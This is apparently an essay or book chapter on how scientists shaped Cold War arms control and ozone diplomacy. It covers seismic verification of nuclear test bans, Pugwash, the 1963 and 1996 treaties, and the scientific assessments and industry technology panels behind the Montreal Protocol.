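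The probability that Soviet scientists were necessary depends on these uncertainties, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is an even chance that the leaders still believed in missile defence when they settled their negotiating position. If they did not, they would have accepted the limits anyway. If they did, someone had to change their minds. Suppose there is also an even chance that American officials could not have done this without help from Soviet scientists. The probability that the scientists were necessary is then 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. Someone who thinks Soviet leaders would have discounted almost anything American officials told them might raise the second probability to 3/4, which gives about 38%. Finding a single memorandum from Keldysh or Millionshchikov to Brezhnev could change these figures considerably.

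The scientists' influence on the treaty's wording is just as hard to establish. In December 1967, Doty and Millionshchikov drew up questions for further study, including whether to treat defences of cities and of missile sites as separate categories. The 1972 treaty allowed one site of each kind. But when Rathjens raised the distinction, he mentioned that the United States had already considered defending its missile sites, so the idea did not originate at that meeting. The terms also suited what each side was already building. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow, and the United States was building its first site beside a missile field in North Dakota.

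## Making compliance checkable: the nuclear test bans

The ABM Treaty depended on Moscow changing its mind about what makes a country safe, but a ban on nuclear testing required less persuasion. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, conclude that Dwight Eisenhower, John Kennedy, Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan all apparently favoured ending every kind of test. At least officially, they were divided over the risk of cheating. A government could sign a ban, keep testing deep underground and claim that the tremors were earthquakes. Scientists had to find out whether monitoring could detect such tests.

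### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air or the ocean produces sound waves and radioactive debris that instruments can detect far away. A deep underground test may release no debris, which leaves ground shaking as the only evidence that crosses a border, and thousands of earthquakes produce similar shaking every year.

The fastest seismic waves, P-waves, are pulses of compression that travel through the deep Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists compare their arrival times at several stations to locate the source. In the 1950s experts also hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from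 others, where the ground should first move down. But background noise often hides the first movement, and the method turned out to be very unreliable.

A better way to tell explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiators of the time. Earthquakes also send slow waves across the Earth's surface, which explosions produce only weakly. Seismologists therefore give each event one magnitude for its P-waves and another for its surface waves. In data from Nevada, the surface-wave magnitudes of earthquakes were on average 0.8 units higher than those of explosions with equal P-waves. Each unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about 6.3 times as large (10^0.8). Monitors often do not need this comparison, because about 90% of events with a magnitude of 4.5 or more start over 30 kilometres down or well out at sea and can only be earthquakes.

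### Thresholds and muffled bombs

A detection threshold is the size of the smallest event that a network can reliably pick up. Telling explosions from earthquakes needs a clearer signal, so the identification threshold is higher. Seismologists state thresholds as magnitudes, but governments care about yield, the energy a bomb releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The conversion depends on the rock around the bomb and along the path of the waves. Richards and Zavales give three formulas, in which *m* is magnitude, *Y* is yield in kilotons and logarithms are to base 10.

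| Where the formula applies | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, as American experts saw it around 1960 | m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, from a 1981 study | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, Kazakhstan, from a 1992 study | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

In early 1960 the American and Soviet governments both proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. For the first row of the table, that limit corresponds to about 19 kilotons (10^((4.75 − 3.9) / (2/3)) ≈ 19). If the two governments had signed, the Americans could have tested bombs about four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could, although the limit looked the same for both. Evidence for this difference was only beginning to appear at the time.

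A state can also try to muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms its surroundings, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to deform them permanently, so the rock springs back and the signal is much weaker. Albert Latter and his colleagues at RAND worked out the theory after a suggestion from Edward Teller, the best-known American opponent of a test ban. They calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like one kiloton. A government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more realistic. The same explosion would then look like 30 kilotons and have little chance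 of escaping notice.

Small chemical explosions in 1960 showed that an underground cavity could muffle a blast's seismic signal, though by less than a factor of 300. Digging the cavity was harder. In 1962 the United States planned to spend $3.2 million and a year building one for a blast of just 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it did not need to hide the work.

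All this became political because the only way to resolve an unidentified event was to send inspectors, and Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies. A lower threshold meant more suspicious tremors and so more visits. In 1960 the United States proposed to inspect perhaps 30% of unidentified events. Suppose that inspectors pick these at random and that a visit always uncovers a real test. A country that cheats once then has a 70% chance of escaping detection. If it cheats five times, the chance that every test escapes detection is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Seismologists can help with the arithmetic, but they have no special knowledge of whether those odds would deter Khrushchev, or what five secret tests would be worth to him. Richards and Zavales think that, from the start of the test-ban debate, governments have asked technical experts how well a system works, and the answer has turned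 into a judgement on whether it works well enough.

### The Geneva conference of 1958

In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Governments chose its members, and no scientific society had a seat. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations.

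Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the selection of the American delegates was political, although John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said that the scientists would need no political guidance. The three delegates were Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban; Robert Bacher, who moderately supported one; and the chairman, James Fisk, whom both camps could regard as neutral. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

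The experts generally agreed that instruments could readily detect tests in the air and the sea, although the Soviet side took several weeks to accept the use of aircraft for collecting radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder, and they determined the size of the whole network. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650, because at least five stations had to record a clear first movement. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, offered a compromise based on five kilotons, and both sides accepted it:

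- 160 to 170 posts on land, including 60 on islands, and about ten ships
- about 30 specialists at each post, with supporting staff
- identification of 90% of underground events equivalent to five kilotons or more
- between 20 and 100 events of that size a year that the network could not identify

These figures rested on a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957.

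*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which Herbert Scoville wrote for his CIA colleagues, lists three political concessions by Fedorov's Soviet delegation: sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country and, in principle, inspections on the ground. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. Scoville reports that every Western representative he asked had dropped this suspicion by the end. The Soviet side had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton explosions, which it would have been unlikely to do if it planned to hide them. Scoville's evidence deserves some weight because he was an intelligence officer writing for other intelligence officers and had little reason to flatter the Soviet Union.

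The report did not resolve the Soviet demand for a veto over each inspection, and the National Security Archive notes that the text was ambiguous about who would staff the posts. Even so, Eisenhower responded immediately, offering on 22 August to begin negotiations and calling the experts' conclusion all the more important because the Soviet experts shared it. The talks opened on 31 October, and the nuclear powers then stopped testing for almost three years. Moscow had announced a halt of its own in March, so the wish to stop predated the conference, but the conference removed Eisenhower's declared reason for delaying the talks.

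### How the consensus came apart

Before its testing pause began, the United States carried out another series of tests in Nevada, including several underground. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator James Wadsworth told Tsarapkin that, based on the new recordings, Penney's network would identify 90% of events only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. The air force seismologist Carl Romney then told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year looked like five-kiloton explosions, instead of 20 to 100. Latter's cavity theory appeared at about the same time.

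Soviet diplomats refused for months to look at the new data. When they sent seismologists to Geneva in November 1959, the two delegations disagreed about nearly everything. According to Barth, no Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph and no American criticised it. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out readings from 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading, and the statistician John Tukey told Riznichenko that other statisticians would find his procedure very peculiar.

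A small difference in how the two sides converted explosive yield (Y, in kilotons) to seismic magnitude (M) greatly changed their estimates of how many earthquakes a monitoring network would have to distinguish from a bomb. The Americans fitted their data with the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, while the Soviet side preferred M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y, so a one-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65 by the first formula and 4.2 by the second. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, the Americans expected that a network would have to pick out a one-kiloton bomb from 25,000 similar or larger earthquakes a year, and the Soviet scientists from only 3,000. The 1981 formula for Nevada gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two magnitudes, although the magnitude scales may not match precisely.

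The data were thin and allowed both readings, and each delegation chose the one that suited its government. The delegations were not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they shared no standards of evidence that held when their governments' interests conflicted. But Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a test ban, argued against his own hopes by helping Latter present the cavity theory, because he thought it was correct. Fedorov instead attacked Latter's motives, asking whether he had come to help end testing or to prevent that. The meeting broke up without a joint statement.

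The mistake in the American estimates did more damage. Romney had told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be hard to distinguish from nuclear tests. Politicians spent years negotiating how many of these events to inspect, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

### Black boxes

Better data brought the two governments closer. In 1960 and 1961 the United States wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. A new research programme, Project Vela, then found that the country had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100. But when seismologists used recordings of a 1961 American test in New Mexico to calculate the bomb's depth, they got about 130 kilometres instead of the actual 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, the explosion would have counted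 as an earthquake. Vela was still encouraging on balance, and American demands fell. By March 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was offering three.

This is the bargaining Sebenius describes. Improved seismology lowered the minimum one side would accept, but the two positions still did not overlap.

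In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested getting round the problem with sealed, automatic seismic stations, which the press called black boxes. These would stand on each country's territory without foreign staff. A host government could not alter the recordings without breaking the seal, so the other side could trust them. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that grew out of the wartime bomb project, described the plan in March 1963 as unmanned stations in the main earthquake zones, with outsiders supervising the equipment and data collection.

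The idea reached the Soviet government quickly. Earlier in 1962, Soviet negotiators had insisted that each country could monitor the other well enough with its own instruments outside the other's borders. In November they proposed automatic stations on Soviet soil, and they soon named three sites and agreed to let foreigners help install the stations. Officials of the two countries exchanged data on background noise at possible locations. The Cuban missile crisis in October helps explain why Moscow became more flexible, but not why it offered automatic stations.

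Two facts reduce Pugwash's share of the credit. The Berkner panel had recommended unmanned stations in March 1959, so London mainly added the seal and the joint Soviet and American backing. The Soviet scientists also had little independence. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites party archives showing that an earlier Pugwash meeting on the test ban, in 1960, went before the Secretariat of the Central Committee. Fedorov, the government's chief expert in Geneva, was among those who asked permission to send a delegation. The Soviet government may well have been glad to have scientists try out an offer it could later disown.

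The proposal for the boxes still failed. The United States wanted about seven stations and would accept them only in addition to inspections, while the Soviet Union would allow three and wanted them to replace inspections. The talks ended on 31 January 1963.

### The 1963 treaty and who brought it about

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When negotiators met in Moscow two weeks later, the Americans tried once more for a complete ban. They had brought the seismologist Frank Press, but their hosts said the Soviet seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days the two sides turned to a partial ban. The Limited, or Partial, Test Ban Treaty permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the tester's borders. It requires no inspections, control posts or black boxes, because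 each party could monitor the other three environments from outside. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 125 parties today.

Admirers of Pugwash often credit it with this treaty. British Pugwash (2025) lists it first among the agreements for which people credit the conferences, then tells the story of the black boxes. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, says the meetings laid the groundwork for the treaty. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), Holden Karnofsky of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy summarises a review which found that people closely involved in the negotiations had credited Pugwash directly. These tributes are some evidence of Pugwash's influence, but participants tend to give credit generously once a popular treaty is in force.

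The black boxes, the scientists' best-known contribution, cannot have shaped the treaty's text. They addressed the problem of underground tests, which the treaty left out. The treaty is virtually identical to a draft that negotiators took up in Moscow in July 1963. That draft was based on a partial ban that the United States and Britain had proposed on 27 August 1962, shortly before the London conference. Eisenhower had already proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere and the ocean in April 1959, but Khrushchev had refused. The conferences may still have improved the climate between the two leaders, but that claim is much harder to test.

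Paul Rubinson (2016), in *Redefining Science*, is harsher about the whole period, arguing that the American government withstood the antinuclear scientists and redefined science as a purely technical activity in the service of national security. He also wrote the favourable review that Karnofsky summarised, and the two positions are compatible. Pugwash may have helped governments reach a treaty that they made sure would not restrict their weapons. The conditions for ratification support this reading. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty on conditions that included an extensive programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories, and Kennedy agreed. Over the next three decades, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

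Frank von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, calls the agreement "an environmental, not an arms-control Treaty". In his account, fear of fallout moved governments. His *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024) describes how volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, in which researchers easily measured radioactive strontium from the tests. Linus Pauling and his allies gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures against testing. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov argued against high-yield tests to Khrushchev in person in 1961. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

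Von Hippel's account fits the text of the treaty better than the Pugwash story does, since the parties banned exactly those tests that spread fallout abroad. His account still gives scientists a large role, because the public could not have measured strontium or estimated its effects without them. But their influence came through newspapers, petitions and anxious parents, and owed little to meetings with Soviet colleagues.

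### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The problem of verifying a ban on underground tests remained, and a private American group reopened it. On 6 August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan declined. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that outsiders might come to verify the halt. The physicist Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan.

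von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, tell what happened next as participants. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around the main Soviet and American test sites. Velikhov had said in October that the scientists would not need anyone's permission. In fact he spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking his government's approval before he signed. Adrian DeWind, the chairman of the NRDC, signed for the Americans. They too needed their government, which had to license the export of the seismometers and allow stations on federal land in Nevada. DeWind's contacts in the Reagan administration speeded up the permits.

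American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July, about two months after the proposal. They set up three stations around the test site. One early measuring point was on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres away. They first recorded the background noise at the surface and later put permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, where it was quieter. Their instruments could record higher frequencies than earthquake research normally used, because small explosions stand out better at those frequencies. In 1979, for example, a Norwegian array had recorded a half-kiloton Soviet test while waves from a distant earthquake were still arriving. The earthquake dominated the recording between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the explosion appeared as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

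The Soviet Union was not testing that year, so the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. The two teams instead used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under the test sites carried seismic waves, which helps in estimating a test's yield from its magnitude, as the formulas in the earlier table show. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking it. A 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who converted that magnitude with the 1981 Nevada formula, without correcting for the rock, would get about 470 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union was cheating.

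The project broke with decades of Soviet secrecy. Soviet governments had refused American inspectors since the 1950s, but now a private group was running instruments near the country's main test site. Gorbachev already wanted a test ban, and the scientists gave him a way to make his offer believable. Velikhov went on to arrange further visits, including one to a disputed radar station in Siberia. The Soviet Union still resumed testing in February 1987, after waiting eighteen months for the United States to stop its own tests.

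In Washington, it changed the debate in Congress before it changed policy. Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram in the House, which voted in August 1986 to stop all tests above one kiloton as long as Moscow did the same. The Senate lacked the votes for another six years. In October 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American tests and required negotiations on a complete ban. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so it is hard to say how much the seismologists influenced the 1992 vote. The quick response in the House is better evidence of their influence.

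Gronlund also credits Cochran, Velikhov, von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev with ending a long dispute over the 1974 treaty. They proposed that both countries jointly measure one test at each site, using both the Soviet seismic method and an American method that needs a cable near the bomb. The governments did this in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Her claim that the efforts of a few scientists were responsible seems too strong, because the experiment needed two governments that wanted the treaty to work, and in 1986 only one did.

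### The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

When Cochran flew to Moscow, an official body called the Group of Scientific Experts had been working on the same problem for ten years. The disarmament conference in Geneva had set it up in 1976, after a proposal by Sweden. Governments nominated its members, who worked by consensus and drew almost no public attention. They planned a worldwide network with common rules for recording and exchanging seismic data, and left diplomats to decide whether it would be good enough for a treaty.

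The group tested its plans in three trials. In 1984 the participating countries mostly exchanged measurements taken from their recordings, such as arrival times. By 1991 they were also exchanging the recordings themselves. The third trial began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and ran continuously as a prototype for the treaty's monitoring system.

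| | NRDC and Soviet Academy | Group of Scientific Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | A private group and a state academy | Experts whom governments nominated |
| Time | About two months from proposal to first equipment | Twenty years |
| Coverage | Two test sites | The whole world |
| Main effect | Showed that Moscow would allow monitoring on its soil | Gave negotiators a tested design |

The group's influence on the treaty's text is easier to trace than Pugwash's influence on the 1963 treaty. Richards and Zavales describe the 1994 design for the third trial as a mix of about 20 arrays (clusters of seismometers that work together) and 30 single stations, or about 50 in all. The later treaty's primary seismic network has 50 stations. Negotiators might have chosen a similar number without the group, but they would have had to guess how well a network of that size worked.

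The full monitoring system consists of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these facilities now operate to the treaty's standards. Of the stations, 170 are seismic (120 of them auxiliary), 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 detect sound in the oceans. The experts of 1958 would have recognised all four methods. The treaty also settles their dispute over inspections. An inspection requires the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, so it is not automatic, but no single state can veto it.

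Cavities came up again in the 1990s, when American opponents of a test ban argued that a country could hide a small test in one. Seismologists rebutted them, and in 1995 a study by JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government, found no technical reason not to sign. Gronlund thinks this study had a large effect on President Bill Clinton. The United States and the other four long-established nuclear powers, including China, signed the treaty in 1996.

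The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. As of July 2026, von Hippel and colleagues counted nine ratifications still missing: those of the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea, Egypt and Iran. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, no one can demand an inspection. Still, 187 states have signed it, and North Korea is the only country that has openly tested since 1998, most recently in 2017. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of very small tests, but they have published no evidence against Russia, and the seismic evidence against China is ambiguous. Because the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, some possible violations will always be too small for any monitoring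 network to detect.

### Why the treaty took so long

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Richards and Zavales note with some regret that they could do this although nobody had built the 170 posts, which would have done about ten times better. If doubts about verification had been the main obstacle, a complete ban should have followed within a few years. The ban took until 1996, and the two superpowers used the time to test new weapons.

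The doubts were reasonable in 1959, when the experts had recordings of a handful of explosions and a worrying new theory. Each year of data weakened them, but people who wanted to keep testing for other reasons could still use the demand for certainty. Weapons designers depended on tests, and the Joint Chiefs had made underground testing a condition of their support in 1963. Technical work could refute the argument that cheating would go undetected, at least for explosions of military importance, but it could not make a government want to stop testing. In July 1986 American scientists had seismometers on Soviet soil, which Kennedy's negotiators had tried and failed to get, and the Reagan administration went on testing in Nevada.

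## Agreeing on the facts before bargaining: ozone and climate

When Soviet and American seismologists met in Geneva in 1959, each delegation defended a formula that suited its own government. The governments that negotiated over the ozone layer in the 1980s could not do this as easily, because scientists from many countries had already reviewed the evidence together and published a single account.

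A joint scientific assessment can change a negotiation in three ways. It narrows the factual dispute, because a delegation finds it harder to rely on a favourite expert who denies the problem, so the argument moves on to who should pay. It can link specific cuts to the harm they would prevent, so a delegate who wants a weaker limit has to accept the extra damage that models predict. It also makes delay harder to defend, because a government that asks for more research has to explain what it still expects to learn.

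Many assessments achieve none of this. Mitchell, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *Global environmental assessments*, compared a range of them and found that their influence depended on three qualities:

- **Salience:** the assessment bears on a decision that its readers have to make, and arrives in time.
- **Credibility:** readers believe its facts and methods.
- **Legitimacy:** readers think that the process was fair and took account of their interests and views.

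*Information as Influence*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group of scholars (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues), stressed that these qualities are judgements, which differ between audiences. A report can convince every atmospheric chemist and still look illegitimate to a government whose scientists had no part in it. Strengthening one quality can also weaken another. If every government reviews a draft, more of them will accept it, but it may come out too late to matter.

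### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that do not burn and are barely toxic. Chemists developed the first of them in 1928 to replace dangerous refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, proposed that these gases threatened the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

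Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can begin again, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

According to Peter Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the hypothesis got little publicity until September, when the American Chemical Society heard it at a national conference. The society thus gave two chemists an audience for work they had done without it. In 1977 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Grundmann's *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) notes that scientists such as Rowland had called for such a ban early on and that consumers also turned to products without CFCs.

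Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone that CFCs had clearly caused. The case rested on models, and their forecasts depended heavily on assumptions. According to Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues, a 1981 assessment estimated that up to about 15% of the ozone could disappear by the middle of the 21st century if emissions continued at their 1974 level. Haas cites one set of projections in which the damage to public health was 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year rather than 1.2%. Chemists could not determine which growth rate was right, because it depended on future sales of refrigerators and foam.

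In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which set up cooperation on research but imposed no binding cuts. The United States and its allies had wanted a ban on CFC spray cans, while the European Community had preferred a cap on production capacity. The United States and the Community each already had the measure they favoured. The two sides could agree only to urge states to control emissions "to the maximum extent practicable".

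Two months later, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The models had not predicted this "ozone hole", and nobody could explain it.

NASA, the American space agency, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, meanwhile led a three-volume international assessment, published in 1986. The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), a history by the treaty's own expert panels, reports that scientists at the time could not yet clearly distinguish any ozone loss due to CFCs from natural variation. But they predicted substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, and a recovery that would take decades or centuries. In 1987, during the negotiations,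 UNEP also convened scientists to compare their models' predictions under different schedules of cuts.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its parties agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the treaty imposed substantial short-term costs to protect people against dangers that were still speculative.

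The ozone hole helped create urgency, but its cause was still in dispute. NASA was flying research aircraft into it as the negotiations ended, and David Fahey, a scientist on the expedition, remembers several competing theories, according to Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*. In October, a month after the signing, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the Senate that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible. This finding came after the 1987 text was settled, but in time to shape its revision.

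In March 1988, the international Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was declining around the world. Governments meeting in London in June 1990 agreed to phase out CFCs and halons by 2000 and added other chemicals to the treaty. Later revisions brought forward several deadlines.

NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, lists these revisions in a table beside the scientific assessments. One assessment appeared in 1989, before the London meeting, another in 1991, before the Copenhagen revision, and another in 1994, before the Vienna revision. This pattern suggests that the assessments influenced the revisions, but it is weak evidence. The protocol requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years in light of expert reports, so a report would have preceded most revisions even if it had no influence on ministers.

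### Who decided on 50%?

Negotiators chose a 50% cut in CFCs in 1987 because it lay between the positions of the American government, which wanted an eventual phase-out, and the European Community, which had begun by wanting little more than a freeze. The figure did not follow from the science, since a 50% cut would have slowed the accumulation of long-lived CFCs without ending it. Suppose, for illustration, that the atmosphere holds 100 units of a CFC that lasts about a century, so one unit breaks down each year, while factories release six. If governments freeze emissions, the total grows by five units a year. If they halve emissions, it grows by two. To stop the growth, they must cut emissions to one unit a year, a reduction of 83%.

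The political scientist Karen Litfin drew a wider lesson from such choices in *Ozone Discourses*. India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science backs the politically correct*, summarises her view that knowledge and power shape each other, which makes framing and interpretation central. In her account, much depended on knowledge brokers, who translate research for policymakers. Many worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They chose which facts to present and what question to ask, but they did not invent facts. One effective choice was to ask how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain instead of how much ozone would disappear. The arithmetic above needs no ozone chemistry, so critics could not dismiss the answer by pointing to doubts about the models. The answer also made a 50% cut look plainly inadequate.

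Haas gives the scientists a larger role. He argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected both the timing and the strictness of the controls. Its most important effect was on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, whose new positions then changed the choices open to everyone else. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members he identified, including Molina, Rowland, McElroy and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. This makes the theory harder to test, because if the chief American negotiator belonged to the community, it influenced American policy almost by definition. A fairer test would be whether scientists had changed Benedick's mind before he took up the cause.

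Other explanations start from commercial interests. According to Grundmann, American CFC producers complained that the spray-can ban gave their European rivals an unfair advantage, and a treaty would restrict the Europeans too. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 DuPont revived the programme and became the first large producer to support international limits. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market" for alternatives (quoted in Dialogue Earth).

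But DuPont's interests depended on the science. Customers had little reason to buy more expensive substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs, and governments had little reason to do that unless they believed the chemists. Falkner himself links the company's change of position in 1986 to the growing evidence. At that point it supported limiting the growth of emissions, not a phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs. Its laboratories can hardly have transformed the prospects for substitutes in those three weeks. The company may have already planned the step and used the report as an occasion to announce it, but the sequence is the best single piece of evidence that an assessment changed the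 position of a powerful opponent of deep cuts.

Grundmann objects that the panel agreed only that ozone was declining worldwide, not on the cause. The objection has some force, but by then the evidence that chlorine was the cause was much stronger over Antarctica, and executives could see where regulation was heading without a complete explanation. European governments were also moving toward stricter controls. Britain had long resisted them. A national group of ozone scientists reported to the British government in 1987 and 1988, and in March 1989 London hosted a conference on faster cuts. That same month, the European Community's twelve members agreed to ban CFCs.

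These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The assessments made unlimited growth in emissions hard to defend but left open a wide range of possible cuts. Within that range, the outcome depended on brokers, American pressure and the readiness of a few chemical companies.

### Experts from the regulated industries

Banning a product also requires a substitute, and atmospheric scientists knew little about refrigeration or cleaning circuit boards. In 1979 the RAND Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. RAND estimated a maximum reduction of 25% at any price, and the Academy's committee estimated 50%. Both relied heavily on information from industry, and people who favoured deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the estimates.

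In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, environmental policy scholar Edward Parson contrasts these studies with the Montreal Protocol's technology panel. The protocol's parties set up expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology, and economics, and merged the technology and economics panels after 1990. The organisers worked in haste in late 1988, so governments had little chance to interfere with membership or methods. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) explains that the panels still report directly to the parties and that governments do not edit their advice.

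The technology panel had separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams, aerosols and other uses. Most members came from companies that used CFCs. At first the panel excluded CFC producers, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. Each group asked narrow questions, such as whether a factory could clean a certain kind of component without CFCs, and how soon. The panel often reported that users could cut their use of CFCs further and faster than expected, and these judgements usually proved right or slightly cautious.

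Companies sent good engineers because they faced a 50% cut and wanted help meeting it. The groups, which had protection from antitrust law, brought together more expertise than even a large firm had. Members also learned where the market was going and earned the respect of their peers. To guard against bias, the organisers chose people who understood one another's technologies but had different commercial interests. A maker of one substitute would expose exaggerated claims for another, and firms that had to buy the new equipment would resist a phase-out that was too fast.

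Parson gives this process much of the credit for the treaty's success, since its original controls were modest. Within fifteen years the parties had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%. UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion 2022* (2022) reports that nearly 99% of the banned substances have been phased out. The panel's members solved problems during their meetings and then urged their colleagues at home to adopt the solutions, so they changed what industry could do while they were assessing it.

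Falkner prefers to credit the companies. Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so corporate research set the limits of what negotiators believed possible. It also affected which chemicals the 1987 protocol left unrestricted. These included HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, in which producers had invested. When governments later took up the question of HCFCs, their positions partly followed the product strategies of their own firms. For example, the British company ICI was moving quickly to chlorine-free chemicals, and the Europeans, except for France, came to favour an early end to some uses of HCFCs.

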